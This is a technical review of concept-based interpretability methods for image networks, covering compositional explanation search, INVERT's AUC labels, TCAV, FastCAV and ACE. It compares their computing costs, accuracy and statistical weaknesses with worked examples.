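La Rosa and Gilpin timed all four searches on 50 random units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. They allowed up to three concepts per formula and ran one unit at a time on an RTX 3090. The concepts came from Cityscapes, an extended version of ADE20K, and Broden, the only one of the three with overlapping labels.

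| Seconds per unit | Cityscapes (25 concepts) | ADE20K (847 concepts) | Broden (1,198 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 2.77 | 450 | 5,929 |
| Beam search with MMESH | 10.37 | 38 | 102 |
| Beam search with counts | 0.17 | 12 | 123 |
| Optimal search | 0.08 | 91 | 5,768 |

Multiplying the per-unit Broden times by the layer's 512 units gives about 35 days for plain beam search and about 15 hours with MMESH. CSAILVision's version of Network Dissection takes about 20 minutes for ResNet-18, though perhaps on different hardware. Plain beam search with Cityscapes would take only about 24 minutes, because there are only 25 concepts to combine.

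Richer annotation therefore adds to the computing required as well as to the labour of drawing the masks. The table does not isolate the effect of annotation, however, because the collections also differ in size. Broden has more than twelve times as many images as the finely annotated part of Cityscapes. Plain beam search has only 1.4 times as many formulas to score on Broden as on ADE20K, but each formula takes about nine times as long.

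The effect of overlapping labels is clearer in the optimal search. With Cityscapes and ADE20K, the counts are exact, and the program had to compute the IoU from the masks for only one formula per unit. With Broden it had to do so for 47, and the number of formulas whose limits it calculated rose from 2.7 million to 128 million. Even so, the optimal search took slightly less time on Broden than plain beam search, so anyone with enough computing time for the plain version could run the optimal one instead.

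The choice between the two faster beam searches depends on the dataset, the network and the length of the formulas. With Cityscapes, MMESH is slower than plain beam search, presumably because handling the boxes takes more time than it saves when there are so few formulas. With Broden, the two faster versions take similar times, and which one was faster varied among the three networks that La Rosa and Gilpin tested. The version with counts is much faster for long formulas. When they allowed up to 20 concepts with ADE20K, it took 0.42 minutes per unit, while MMESH took 26.6.

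Concepts in text can be free to annotate but still take a lot of computing to search. Mu and Andreas used 10,000 pairs of sentences to explain the units of a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Their concepts were mostly words and parts of speech, such as "the second sentence contains *nobody*", which a program can mark. But nearly every input has many of these concepts at once, and La Rosa and Gilpin warn that their optimal search can slow down on such data because it has few or no exact counts to use.

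The optimal search is also slow for units that don't match any particular concept, because thousands of formulas have similar scores. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running a beam search first and using the optimal search only for units whose IoU exceeds Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04.

### What beam search misses

La Rosa and Gilpin used the optimal search to check beam search's results on Broden. The two searches returned different formulas for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. These differences seem to matter much less with Cityscapes and ADE20K, where labels don't overlap, since the paper reports them only for overlapping concepts.

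These percentages include ties, where beam search found a formula with the same IoU but a different structure. Excluding ties, beam search missed a higher-scoring formula for about 7%, 23% and 28% of the units.

Optimal search found only slightly higher scores. Over the units with different answers, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. A difference of 0.002 to 0.004 is unlikely to matter when most of the active area lies outside the label in both cases. For someone who wants a general idea of what each unit responds to, the gain does not seem worth running optimal search for 34 days instead of MMESH for 15 hours.

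Labels with similar scores can still describe different things, though. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. The first describes white tables and white sinks, while the second includes sinks of any colour. Beam search cannot return to a pair it has dropped. It would have found the second formula if it had kept "white AND table" after the second step, so it must have dropped that pair because five others scored higher at the time.

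A label that ties for the highest IoU can also be misleading. Beam search described another unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But Broden has no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so there is no evidence for that part of the label. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in Broden.

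### Explaining weaker responses

All these searches explain only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the weaker ones matter. They divided the activations above zero into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm, then blanked out one range at a time. Blanking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's answers, blanking any of the others changed 11.6% to 13.8%, and blanking only the strongest 0.5% changed 12.9%. A label based only on the strongest activations therefore leaves out weaker ones that affect the output about as much.

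They then searched for a separate formula for each range, which multiplies the work by five. For the 512-unit layer with Broden, five searches per unit would take about three days with MMESH and almost six months with plain beam search, if every range took as long as the strongest 0.5%. The lower ranges may well take longer, because they contain more active pixels and the program can skip fewer empty parts of the data. Using more than five ranges seems to add little, since fewer than about 30% of the labels were new with 10 or 15 ranges.

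For some units, the extra formulas add detail. One unit responds to streets at every activation level, but in more specific settings as the activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across the five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest responses. Both figures depend on how the researchers interpreted the labels, and a unit with five labels has more chances to have some that seem unrelated.

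Searching the lowest range is mostly a waste of computing. In 93% of the ResNet-18 units examined, the label for that range was generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the search returned the same kind of label for networks that had never been trained. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, explained all five ranges for 512 units with human-drawn ADE20K masks, which took 2,560 searches. The mean IoU was 0.219 in the lowest range and 0.070 in the highest, because the generic labels cover a large part of every image. Ranking the labels by IoU would therefore put the least informative ones first.

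## INVERT: replacing masks with image-level labels

Most of the computation in a search over formulas goes into combining masks and comparing them with activation maps. INVERT (Inverse Recognition) avoids this by discarding all information about location before the search starts. Bykov and colleagues reduce each unit's response to one number per image and compare these numbers with labels that record only whether an image contains a concept.

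INVERT is named for reversing ordinary training, in which people choose the concepts and the network learns to recognise them. INVERT starts with a trained unit and looks for the concept it recognises best.

INVERT normally reduces a convolutional unit's activation map to a single number by taking the average. It can use the maximum instead, and the choice can affect the label. A unit that responds strongly to a small, distant bird has a high maximum, but its average may be low because most of the map is near zero. Neurons in fully connected layers already produce a single number, so INVERT can label them, although Network Dissection cannot. INVERT also works for vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

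### Scoring a unit by how it ranks images

Let $f(x)$ be the unit's number for image $x$, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the image has the concept and 0 if not. With $N_1$ images that have the concept and $N_0$ that don't, the score is

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f,c)=\frac{1}{N_0N_1}\sum_{x:\,c(x)=0}\;\sum_{y:\,c(y)=1}\mathbf{1}[f(x)<f(y)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation.

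Suppose a unit has activations of 0.9 and 0.4 for two images with dogs, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for three images without. Pairing each dog image with each dogless image gives six pairs. The activation of 0.9 is higher than all three for the dogless images, and 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUC for "dog" is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

INVERT's score depends only on the order of the activations, so replacing 0.9 with 90 would leave it unchanged if the order stayed the same. INVERT therefore needs no activation threshold and uses both weak and strong activations, whereas Network Dissection uses only the strongest 0.5%.

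### Searching ImageNet's labels

Bykov and colleagues mostly used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. They added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. These extra labels required no human work. WordNet already records that a garbage truck is a kind of truck, so a program can mark every "garbage truck" image as "truck".

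The search works like the beam search over masks, except that AND, OR and NOT operate on lists of 50,000 yes-or-no labels. With 1,473 concepts and their negations, the program first computes 2,946 AUCs. If it keeps the best three formulas, each further concept adds 4 × 3 × 1,473 = 17,676 AUCs. A search for formulas of three concepts therefore takes 2,946 + 2 × 17,676 = 38,298 AUCs per unit. Each AUC uses one label per image, so the search uses about 1.9 billion labels per unit. Masks of 112 by 112 pixels would multiply this number by 12,544.

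Many of the 38,298 formulas are useless on ImageNet, because no image is labeled with two classes. "Beagle AND teapot" matches no image, and "beagle AND NOT teapot" matches the same images as "beagle". Connectives other than OR become useful with the WordNet categories, as in "truck AND NOT pickup".

### Why labels need a minimum number of images

The program can restrict the search to formulas that match at least a share $\alpha$ of the images and at most a share $\beta$, normally one half. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation set, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.2% excludes single-class labels.

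When labels don't have to match a minimum share of the images, a single class usually has the highest AUC. Bykov and colleagues found this for 50 random units from each of four networks, and call it a trade-off between simplicity and precision. For a unit in ResNet18 that responds to large vehicles, the least restricted of three labels was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which matches 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.960. With a minimum of 0.5%, the label covered recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, and the AUC was 0.923. With a minimum of 1%, it covered public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC was 0.823.

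The drop follows almost directly from the formula. On ImageNet, any label is a collection of whole classes of equal size, so its AUC is close to the average of those classes' AUCs. If three kinds of vehicle score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 separately, joining them with OR gives about 0.96. An average cannot exceed its highest value, so a combination can score higher than its best class only by the tiny amount gained when images of the other classes stop counting as negatives.

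This makes AUC a poor guide to how broad a label should be. Suppose a unit ranks all 250 images of five dog breeds above all other images, in random order within the 250. A label covering all five breeds has an AUC of 1, and "beagle" has 0.998, because only 200 of its 49,950 negative images are of the other four breeds. In a real unit, small differences between breeds could easily put "beagle" ahead. An IoU computed over whole images, counting the top 250 as active, would be 1 for the five breeds and 0.2 for "beagle".

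*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares 18 scores and reports a related weakness in AUC, which failed the paper's tests with missing and extra labels. The paper advises against relying on AUC alone. IoU, ordinary correlation and AUPRC passed the tests. AUPRC drops sharply when many images without the concept rank near the top.

A unit can also have a high AUC and still produce many false positives if the concept is rare. The vehicle label with an AUC of 0.960 matches 150 images. On average, about 4% of the other 49,850 images, or roughly 2,000, rank above each matching image. The unit responds more strongly to those vehicles than to most other images, but someone looking through its strongest responses might see few of them.

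The problem may be worse in datasets where labels overlap. On ADE20K images, the average AUC in four layers of two networks was between 0.88 and 0.90 for labels of one concept, and rose above 0.995 in all four for labels of two, which is suspiciously high. A label such as "A AND B" may match only one image, and its AUC is then the share of other images that this image outranks. With thousands of pairs to try, some such image is likely to rank near the top. The minimum share $\alpha$ would prevent this, but its default is zero.

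### What the significance test rules out

AUC has an established statistical test, unlike IoU, which is judged against a conventional threshold. The number of pairs counted in the AUC formula is the statistic of the Mann–Whitney U test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the concept were unrelated to the activations.

In the toy example, there are ten ways to assign the two dog images to five ranks, all equally likely if dogs don't affect the unit's activation. In two of them, the dog images win at least five of the six pairs. The probability of scoring at least 0.83 by chance is 2/10, or 0.4 if we also count an equally strong tendency to activate more on images without dogs, so five images are too few to conclude anything.

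With the full validation set, a small preference is enough. If there is no relation, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N_0+N_1+1}{12\,N_0N_1}},$$

which is about 0.041 for one ImageNet class. Any class with an AUC above 0.58 thus passes the usual 0.05 level.

Bykov and colleagues give an example of a badly chosen label for a vision transformer unit, which fails the significance test with a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels for the same unit all have p-values below 0.005. But INVERT chooses the best of many candidate labels, and they describe no correction for this. At the 0.05 level, a unit unrelated to any concept would pass the test for about 74 of the 1,473 classes on average, and its best class would typically have an AUC of around 0.63. Dividing the 0.05 level by 1,473 to correct for the number of classes raises the required AUC for a class to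 about 0.67.

Labels with AUCs above 0.9 would easily pass a corrected significance threshold, so the missing correction probably changes few of the single-class results. It matters more for formulas that match very few images. If a formula matches only one image out of 20,000 and that image ranks first, the p-value is 0.0001, even though the program may have tried thousands of formulas to find it.

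Passing the test is also weak evidence of quality. A class with an AUC of 0.6 passes at the 0.05 level, although the unit ranks a random image of that class above a random image from outside it only 60% of the time.

### Running time

INVERT was faster than Mu and Andreas's mask-based search in a test by Bykov and colleagues. They ran both methods on 2,048 units of FCOS-ResNet50, an object detector trained on COCO, with formulas of one to three concepts. They report the times only in a chart, whose scale goes up to about 10 hours, which would be about 18 seconds per unit.

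Plain beam search over masks can take much less or much more than that. By La Rosa and Gilpin's timings, it takes under two hours for 2,048 units with Cityscapes and about 140 days with Broden. The two teams used different graphics cards and networks, but those differences are small next to the factor of 2,000 between these two times. INVERT's advantage in hours is therefore specific to the setting in which it was measured.

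The INVERT timing experiment seems to have required little computation for the mask-based search. If that search compared masks at the 7 by 7 size of its activation maps, each image had only 49 positions. The paper does not give the number of images or concepts in the timing run. If the run used COCO's 80 categories and kept three formulas at each step, INVERT had to score only 2,080 formulas per unit, compared with 38,298 for ImageNet.

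Better search algorithms have since made mask-based methods faster, narrowing the gap with INVERT. With La Rosa and Gilpin's count-based beam search, the Cityscapes time falls to about six minutes for 2,048 units. Computing time is therefore little reason to give up masks when a dataset already has them and has few concepts. The stronger reason to use INVERT is that most datasets have no masks.

### Accuracy on units with a known answer

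The output units of a trained network have correct labels by design, whereas the correct label for most hidden units is unknown. For example, a classifier's "beagle" output should get the label "beagle". Bykov and colleagues ran both methods on the outputs of five networks and counted how many labels were correct.

| Network | Probing images | INVERT | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | COCO | 98.77% | 95.06% |
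| FCN | COCO | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| DenseNet161 | ImageNet | 86.9% | 19.1% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 82.2% | 19.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 73.2% | 19.2% |

The two COCO networks outline objects, so their outputs have activation maps that can be compared with COCO's real masks. The two methods perform similarly on these networks. For Mask R-CNN, the percentages correspond to 80 correct labels out of 81 for INVERT and 77 for the other method. For FCN, both methods' percentages correspond to 20 out of 21. The tests had 80 and 20 categories respectively, so the extra output in each network is presumably "background", which has no label to find. If so, INVERT identified every real category in both networks without using the masks. It took the maximum of each map here instead of the average, which makes sense for objects that may be small.

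The ImageNet comparison is much less fair to Network Dissection. The masks were only filled-in bounding boxes, and the method was not designed for classifier outputs, which give one number per image instead of an activation map.

Some arithmetic suggests how it can fail even with a perfect classifier. The test used 20,000 images, or about 20 per class. If the program treats the single number as a map that fills the whole image, its 0.5% threshold makes 100 images fully active, five times as many as the class has.

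Suppose all 20 images of the correct class are among the 100, and their boxes cover 30% of each image. The intersection is 20 × 0.3 = 6 image areas and the union is 100, so the IoU is 0.06. Suppose a wrong class also has 20 images, with only ten among the 100, but its boxes cover 80% of each image. The intersection is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the union is 100 + 8 = 108, so the IoU is 0.074. The wrong class scores higher because its objects are larger.

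Network Dissection scores about 19% for all three classifiers, while INVERT ranges from 73% to 87%, so the set-up probably limited Network Dissection more than the networks did. The ImageNet rows show that INVERT can label units for which no suitable masks or maps exist, but not that image-level labels give better answers than masks. The COCO rows are better evidence on that question.

Output units are also the easiest to label, since training pushed each one towards a single concept on the list. For hidden units, Bykov and colleagues tried a more indirect test with Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. For each of 46 categories that also exist in ImageNet, they found the hidden unit with the highest AUC on ImageNet. They then put these units on a common scale and assigned each Caltech photograph to the category whose unit responded most strongly.

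With no further training, this classified 40% to 62.5% of the photographs correctly, depending on the network, compared with 2% for guessing. (The paper gives the best result as 69.5% in its text but 62.5% in its table.) Networks with a newly trained output layer classified 92% to 98% correctly. So units chosen with one dataset's labels can recognise the same things in another dataset. The test used only the best unit for each category, so it is weak evidence about the labels of typical hidden units.

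### When masks and labels disagree

The two methods often choose different concepts for hidden units. Bykov and colleagues compared them on a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, using ADE20K images and labels of one concept.

| Layer group | Method | Mean IoU of its labels | Mean AUC of its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Network Dissection | 0.058 | 0.837 |
| Last | INVERT | 0.006 | 0.896 |
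| Second to last | Network Dissection | 0.012 | 0.555 |
| Second to last | INVERT | 0.001 | 0.883 |

Each method does best on its own score. In the last group, the labels from Network Dissection also have a fairly high AUC, so they would look acceptable to someone using INVERT. In the second-to-last group, their AUC is barely better than chance, and INVERT's labels hardly overlap with the active areas. An IoU of 0.012 is below Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04, so Network Dissection would reject most of its labels there. The low scores from both methods would then suggest that the units don't match anything on the list very precisely.

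Network Dissection labeled one unit in the second-to-last group "car", while INVERT labeled it "ocean". Some of the unit's strongest activations come from ocean images, yet its IoU for "ocean" is zero. This can happen if the unit responds moderately across a whole ocean photograph, so that its average activation is high but no single location reaches the top 0.5%.

Bykov and colleagues see such cases as a limitation of IoU, which seems too strong, because the activations they show are averages over the map, the same values INVERT uses to compute the AUC. "Ocean" describes the images in which the unit responds most overall, while "car" describes some of the places where its response peaks. "Ocean" is therefore the better label for a researcher who wants to know which images activate the unit, and "car" for one who wants to know what the unit locates within an image.

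Averaging over the image makes it impossible to distinguish concepts that always occur together. If ships and water appear in exactly the same photographs in the probing dataset, then "ship" and "water" have the same AUC for every unit. A mask would show whether the active area lies on the ship or on the water. With image-level labels, the only remedy is to add photographs in which one appears without the other.

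### Adding a concept: the watermark experiment

Adding images takes much less work when they need no masks. Earlier studies had found that classifiers trained on ImageNet respond to Chinese watermarks, because some training photographs contain them. ImageNet has no label for watermarks, so INVERT could not report them. For neuron 154 in ResNet18, it returned "African chameleon".

Bykov and colleagues then made two new concepts, Chinese text and Latin text, with 50 images each. A program made the images by overlaying randomly generated text on random ImageNet photographs. After they added these 100 images to the original 50,000, the label of neuron 154 changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

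The network had not changed, and the new images made up only 0.2% of the dataset. "African chameleon" had been the best label available. Because the overlays were on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the unit can't have been reacting to a different style of picture. The Latin images help to show that it does not respond equally to all text.

The experiment required almost no annotation, because the program that drew the watermarks could also label the images that had them. It could have produced masks just as easily. But someone had to suspect watermarks beforehand. A researcher who didn't would have had a statistically significant label and little reason to look further.

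### Merging labelled datasets

Combining two datasets generally requires labels for both sets of concepts on both sets of images. For datasets whose concepts do not overlap, such as flowers and faces, Bykov and colleagues propose automatically marking every flower as absent from the face photographs and every facial attribute as absent from the flower photographs. This requires no extra annotation, but the assumed labels can be wrong, for example when someone in a portrait is wearing a rose.

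The watermark experiment relied on the same assumption, since it treated the original photographs as having no Chinese text. But the unit presumably learned to respond to Chinese text because similar photographs contain it. At an AUC of 0.99, about 500 original images ranked above each artificial watermark image on average. Some of those may contain real watermarks, in which case the score is slightly too low.

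Wrong negatives of this kind usually lower a unit's score only slightly. If 5% of the supposed negatives contain the concept, a unit that ranks every image perfectly still scores about 0.975.

Differences between the datasets can mislead more. Suppose a researcher merges 5,000 flower photographs with 5,000 portraits, and a unit responds to green backgrounds. It responds more strongly to every flower than to any face, but does not distinguish one flower from another. For a species with 50 photographs, the unit's response is higher than for other flowers in about half of the pairs and higher than for faces in all of them, which gives an AUC of about 0.75. That is highly significant, and it would be about the same for every flower species. The unit would be labelled with whichever species happened to score highest. Running the search on the flower photographs alone would expose the problem,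 because the AUCs would fall to about 0.5.

The safer alternative is to label every image for every concept. At the review speeds in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, labelling 10,000 images for 50 concepts would take about 180 to 480 hours. Drawing outlines would take longer, but labelling is still a lot of work for a researcher who only wants to know whether a network has learned one concept.

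## TCAV and ACE: testing concepts from example images

A few dozen example images can be enough to test a single concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept such as stripes raises a network's output for a class such as "zebra". The user picks a concept, a class and a layer, and gets one number rather than names for individual units.

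### From example images to a score

The user collects images that show the concept and a set of random images. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer, so each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the concept images from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) $v_C$ is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the side with the concept images.

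Next, the program takes images of the class. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ the rest of the network, from that layer to the output for class $k$. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is

$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the output rises with each activation, so $S_{C,k}(x)$ is how fast it would rise if the activations moved in the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is positive:

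$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). One zebra photograph has a gradient of (2, 1), so its sensitivity is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Three more have gradients of (1, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), which give sensitivities of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score depends only on their signs, so a high score means that the effect is consistent, but it may be small.

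The classifier returns a direction even if the "concept" images are random too. Photographs of one class probably have similar gradients, so a meaningless direction can easily score close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

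They also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written in the image, and varied how many of these captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each one relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for pictures and captions closely followed these results. Fifty people used heat maps from two of the networks to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and were right only 52% of the time.

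### What one test costs

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used 30 search engine images per concept. Checking 30 images takes under two minutes at the review speeds given earlier. The random images need no labels.

The network processes every image once, and each class image also needs one backward pass to compute its gradient. The gradients don't depend on the concept, so a program can store and reuse them for every concept it tests.

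Training the classifiers takes much longer. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 135 seconds per direction for ResNet50, with 60 concept images and 60 random ones. At that rate, 500 runs take about 19 hours for one concept in one layer. Testing all 1,197 Broden concepts this way would take about two and a half years, so the original TCAV is practical only for a short list of concepts.

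FastCAV averages the activations of the concept images, subtracts the average over all images (concept and random), and scales the result to length 1, so it doesn't need to train a classifier. This took 1.1 seconds per direction for ResNet50, which reduces the 500 runs to about nine minutes and the full Broden list to about eight days. Across the networks tested, FastCAV was on average 46 times as fast as training classifiers, and its directions separated concept images from random ones about as accurately. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as in the search-engine experiment.

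### Asking about a class instead of a unit

Network Dissection and INVERT start from a unit and look for the concept that fits it best. In TCAV, a concept can be spread over many units, because its direction may combine all the activations in a layer. The TCAV score is also based on the network's output, which partly meets the objection that a unit may match a concept without affecting the output. However, the score only describes the effect of a very small step in the concept direction, and real images with and without stripes may differ in other ways.

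TCAV tests only the concepts its user chooses. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell" and "female" to the class "apron", but only because they tested those concepts. A low score for one concept does not show what the network uses instead.

A medical expert may already have a suitable list of concepts. Kim and colleagues used the signs that doctors look for to test a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for the mild grade, although it indicates a more severe grade. The network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight.

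### Different examples, different directions

The result can depend heavily on where the example images come from. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed directions for 32 concepts in a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal. The two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet both sets of directions detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88.

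Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the collections is responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Unit labels also depend on the collection used. When the team ran Network Dissection with each collection, 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other.

Some of the disagreement between directions probably comes from the classifier. When Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images fixed and changed only the random ones, the classifier's directions for ResNet50 still had an average similarity of just 0.40. A layer has far more activations than there are example images, so many boundaries perfectly separate the concept images from the random ones.

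A classifier can also recognise a concept by the things that usually accompany it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier for each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", and collected its false positives, such as images without horses that it classified as horses. They then trained a second classifier for each concept, using these false positives as the positive examples. The second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy on real examples, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers, even though they were trained without any correct examples of the concept. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept.

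The two directions had an average similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on accompanying features. This seems less certain, because the first classifier selected the training images for the second. The second would therefore partly reproduce the first's direction even if that direction represented only horses.

Concept directions also vary for reasons largely unrelated to sampling. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that they can be inconsistent between layers, overlap with the directions of related concepts, and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

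### What repeated runs and better estimates can fix

The significance test in TCAV covers only one source of error, the choice of random images. The concept images stay the same in all 500 runs. If every striped example also shows grass, every direction may include grass, and the concept can still pass the test easily. The test is also very sensitive with 500 runs. An average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a t-value of about 4.5, which is highly significant even though the effect hardly matters.

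In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments with images, text and tables agree with this.

The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, however, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. In the two-neuron example, turning the direction from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) changes the second photograph's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.2, so the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Sensitivities near zero can keep changing sign however many random images the user adds. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the results. For a stable direction, they recommend one large set and a difference of averages, much as in FastCAV.

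Using averages also avoids a systematic error in directions found by a classifier. Suppose stripes raise only neuron 1, while brightness raises neurons 1 and 2 equally. A classifier can cancel out brightness by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, but this gives a direction proportional to (1, −1) instead of the stripe direction, (1, 0). If the striped and random images are equally bright on average, the difference between their average activations is (1, 0). *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls unrelated signals such as brightness "distractors" and proposes "pattern-based" directions that ignore them.

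If the striped examples are brighter than the random images, the difference of averages also includes brightness. FastCAV's directions were much more stable than the classifier's, with an average similarity of 0.82 for ResNet50, but it computed them all from the same concept images, so they could all include the same unintended feature.

One way to find out is to check where in an image the direction responds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose several such checks, including a comparison with segmentation masks. A careful TCAV user may therefore still need masks, but only for the concepts being tested.

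### ACE: letting the program find the examples

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues tried to remove the need for users to choose concepts. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), needs only a trained classifier and some images of a class. They applied it to Inception-V3, using 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes.

ACE first cuts every image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 patches per image). Small patches tend to show colours and textures, while larger ones show parts or whole objects. It enlarges each patch to the size of a normal input, runs it through the network, and groups the patches into 25 clusters by their activations. It keeps the 40 patches nearest to the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that are too small or come from too few images. Each remaining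 cluster then serves as a set of concept images for TCAV.

ACE takes much more computing than TCAV with a user's own examples. Each image yields 145 patches, so 50 images per class require 7,250 forward passes, and 100 classes require 725,000, more than eleven times the number of images in Broden. ACE then scores up to 25 concepts per class. With 500 runs per concept, at the 45 seconds per run that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured for Inception-v3, scoring a single class would take up to six and a half days. FastCAV would reduce this to about an hour and a half.

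ACE can find concepts that nobody thought to test. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48. When they removed the five highest-scoring concepts from test images, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

ACE can only find concepts that appear as a patch in the class's images, so it would miss something like the number of people in a photograph. It can also return the same concept several times. For one class it found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similar scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represents them differently.

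### Who names the clusters?

ACE returns groups of patches without names. People generally agree on which patches belong together. When 30 participants picked the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. Participants agreed less on what to call each cluster. On average, 56% of them used the most common word for a cluster or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would be separate concepts in Broden.

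With up to 25 clusters per class, all 1,000 ImageNet classes could produce 25,000 clusters to name. At half a minute each (a guess), naming them would take about 200 hours. This is far less time than outlining the objects in COCO took, but the names are harder to reuse because ACE's clusters depend on the activations of one layer, so another layer or network needs new clusters.

Users can reduce the number of clusters. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, uses ten per class by default. Shorter lists of concepts are probably more useful. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 125 participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32.

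### From clusters to factorisation

Clustering assigns each patch to a single concept, even if it shows both a wheel and asphalt. Later methods mostly replace it with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each patch as a mixture. If the matrix $A$ holds the activations of $n$ patches, with one row per patch, the program looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

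$$A\approx UW .$$

The $r$ rows of $W$ are the concepts, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. One patch might be 0.7 of the "wheel" row plus 0.3 of the "asphalt" row. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) traces this approach from ICE, which replaced ACE's clustering with factorisation, to CRAFT, which factorises repeatedly to split concepts into narrower ones. Sparse autoencoders are used for the same purpose, with much larger dictionaries.

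Factorisation seems to capture more of what affects the output than ACE does. *FACE* (2025) tested ACE and three factorisation methods, its own and two older ones, on a ResNet-34 by adding and deleting concepts. Its own method scored highest, and ACE scored substantially lower than all three. The paper attributes ACE's low score partly to the artificial edges created by cutting out patches.

Factorisation can also shorten an explanation that is too long. Kondapaneni and colleagues started from heat maps for the individual units of a ResNet-34 and reduced the thousands of maps for each image to ten. Factorising all of them would have taken too much computing, so they first selected the maps with the highest totals. To check the result, they outlined the distinguishing marks of birds by hand in 300 photographs.

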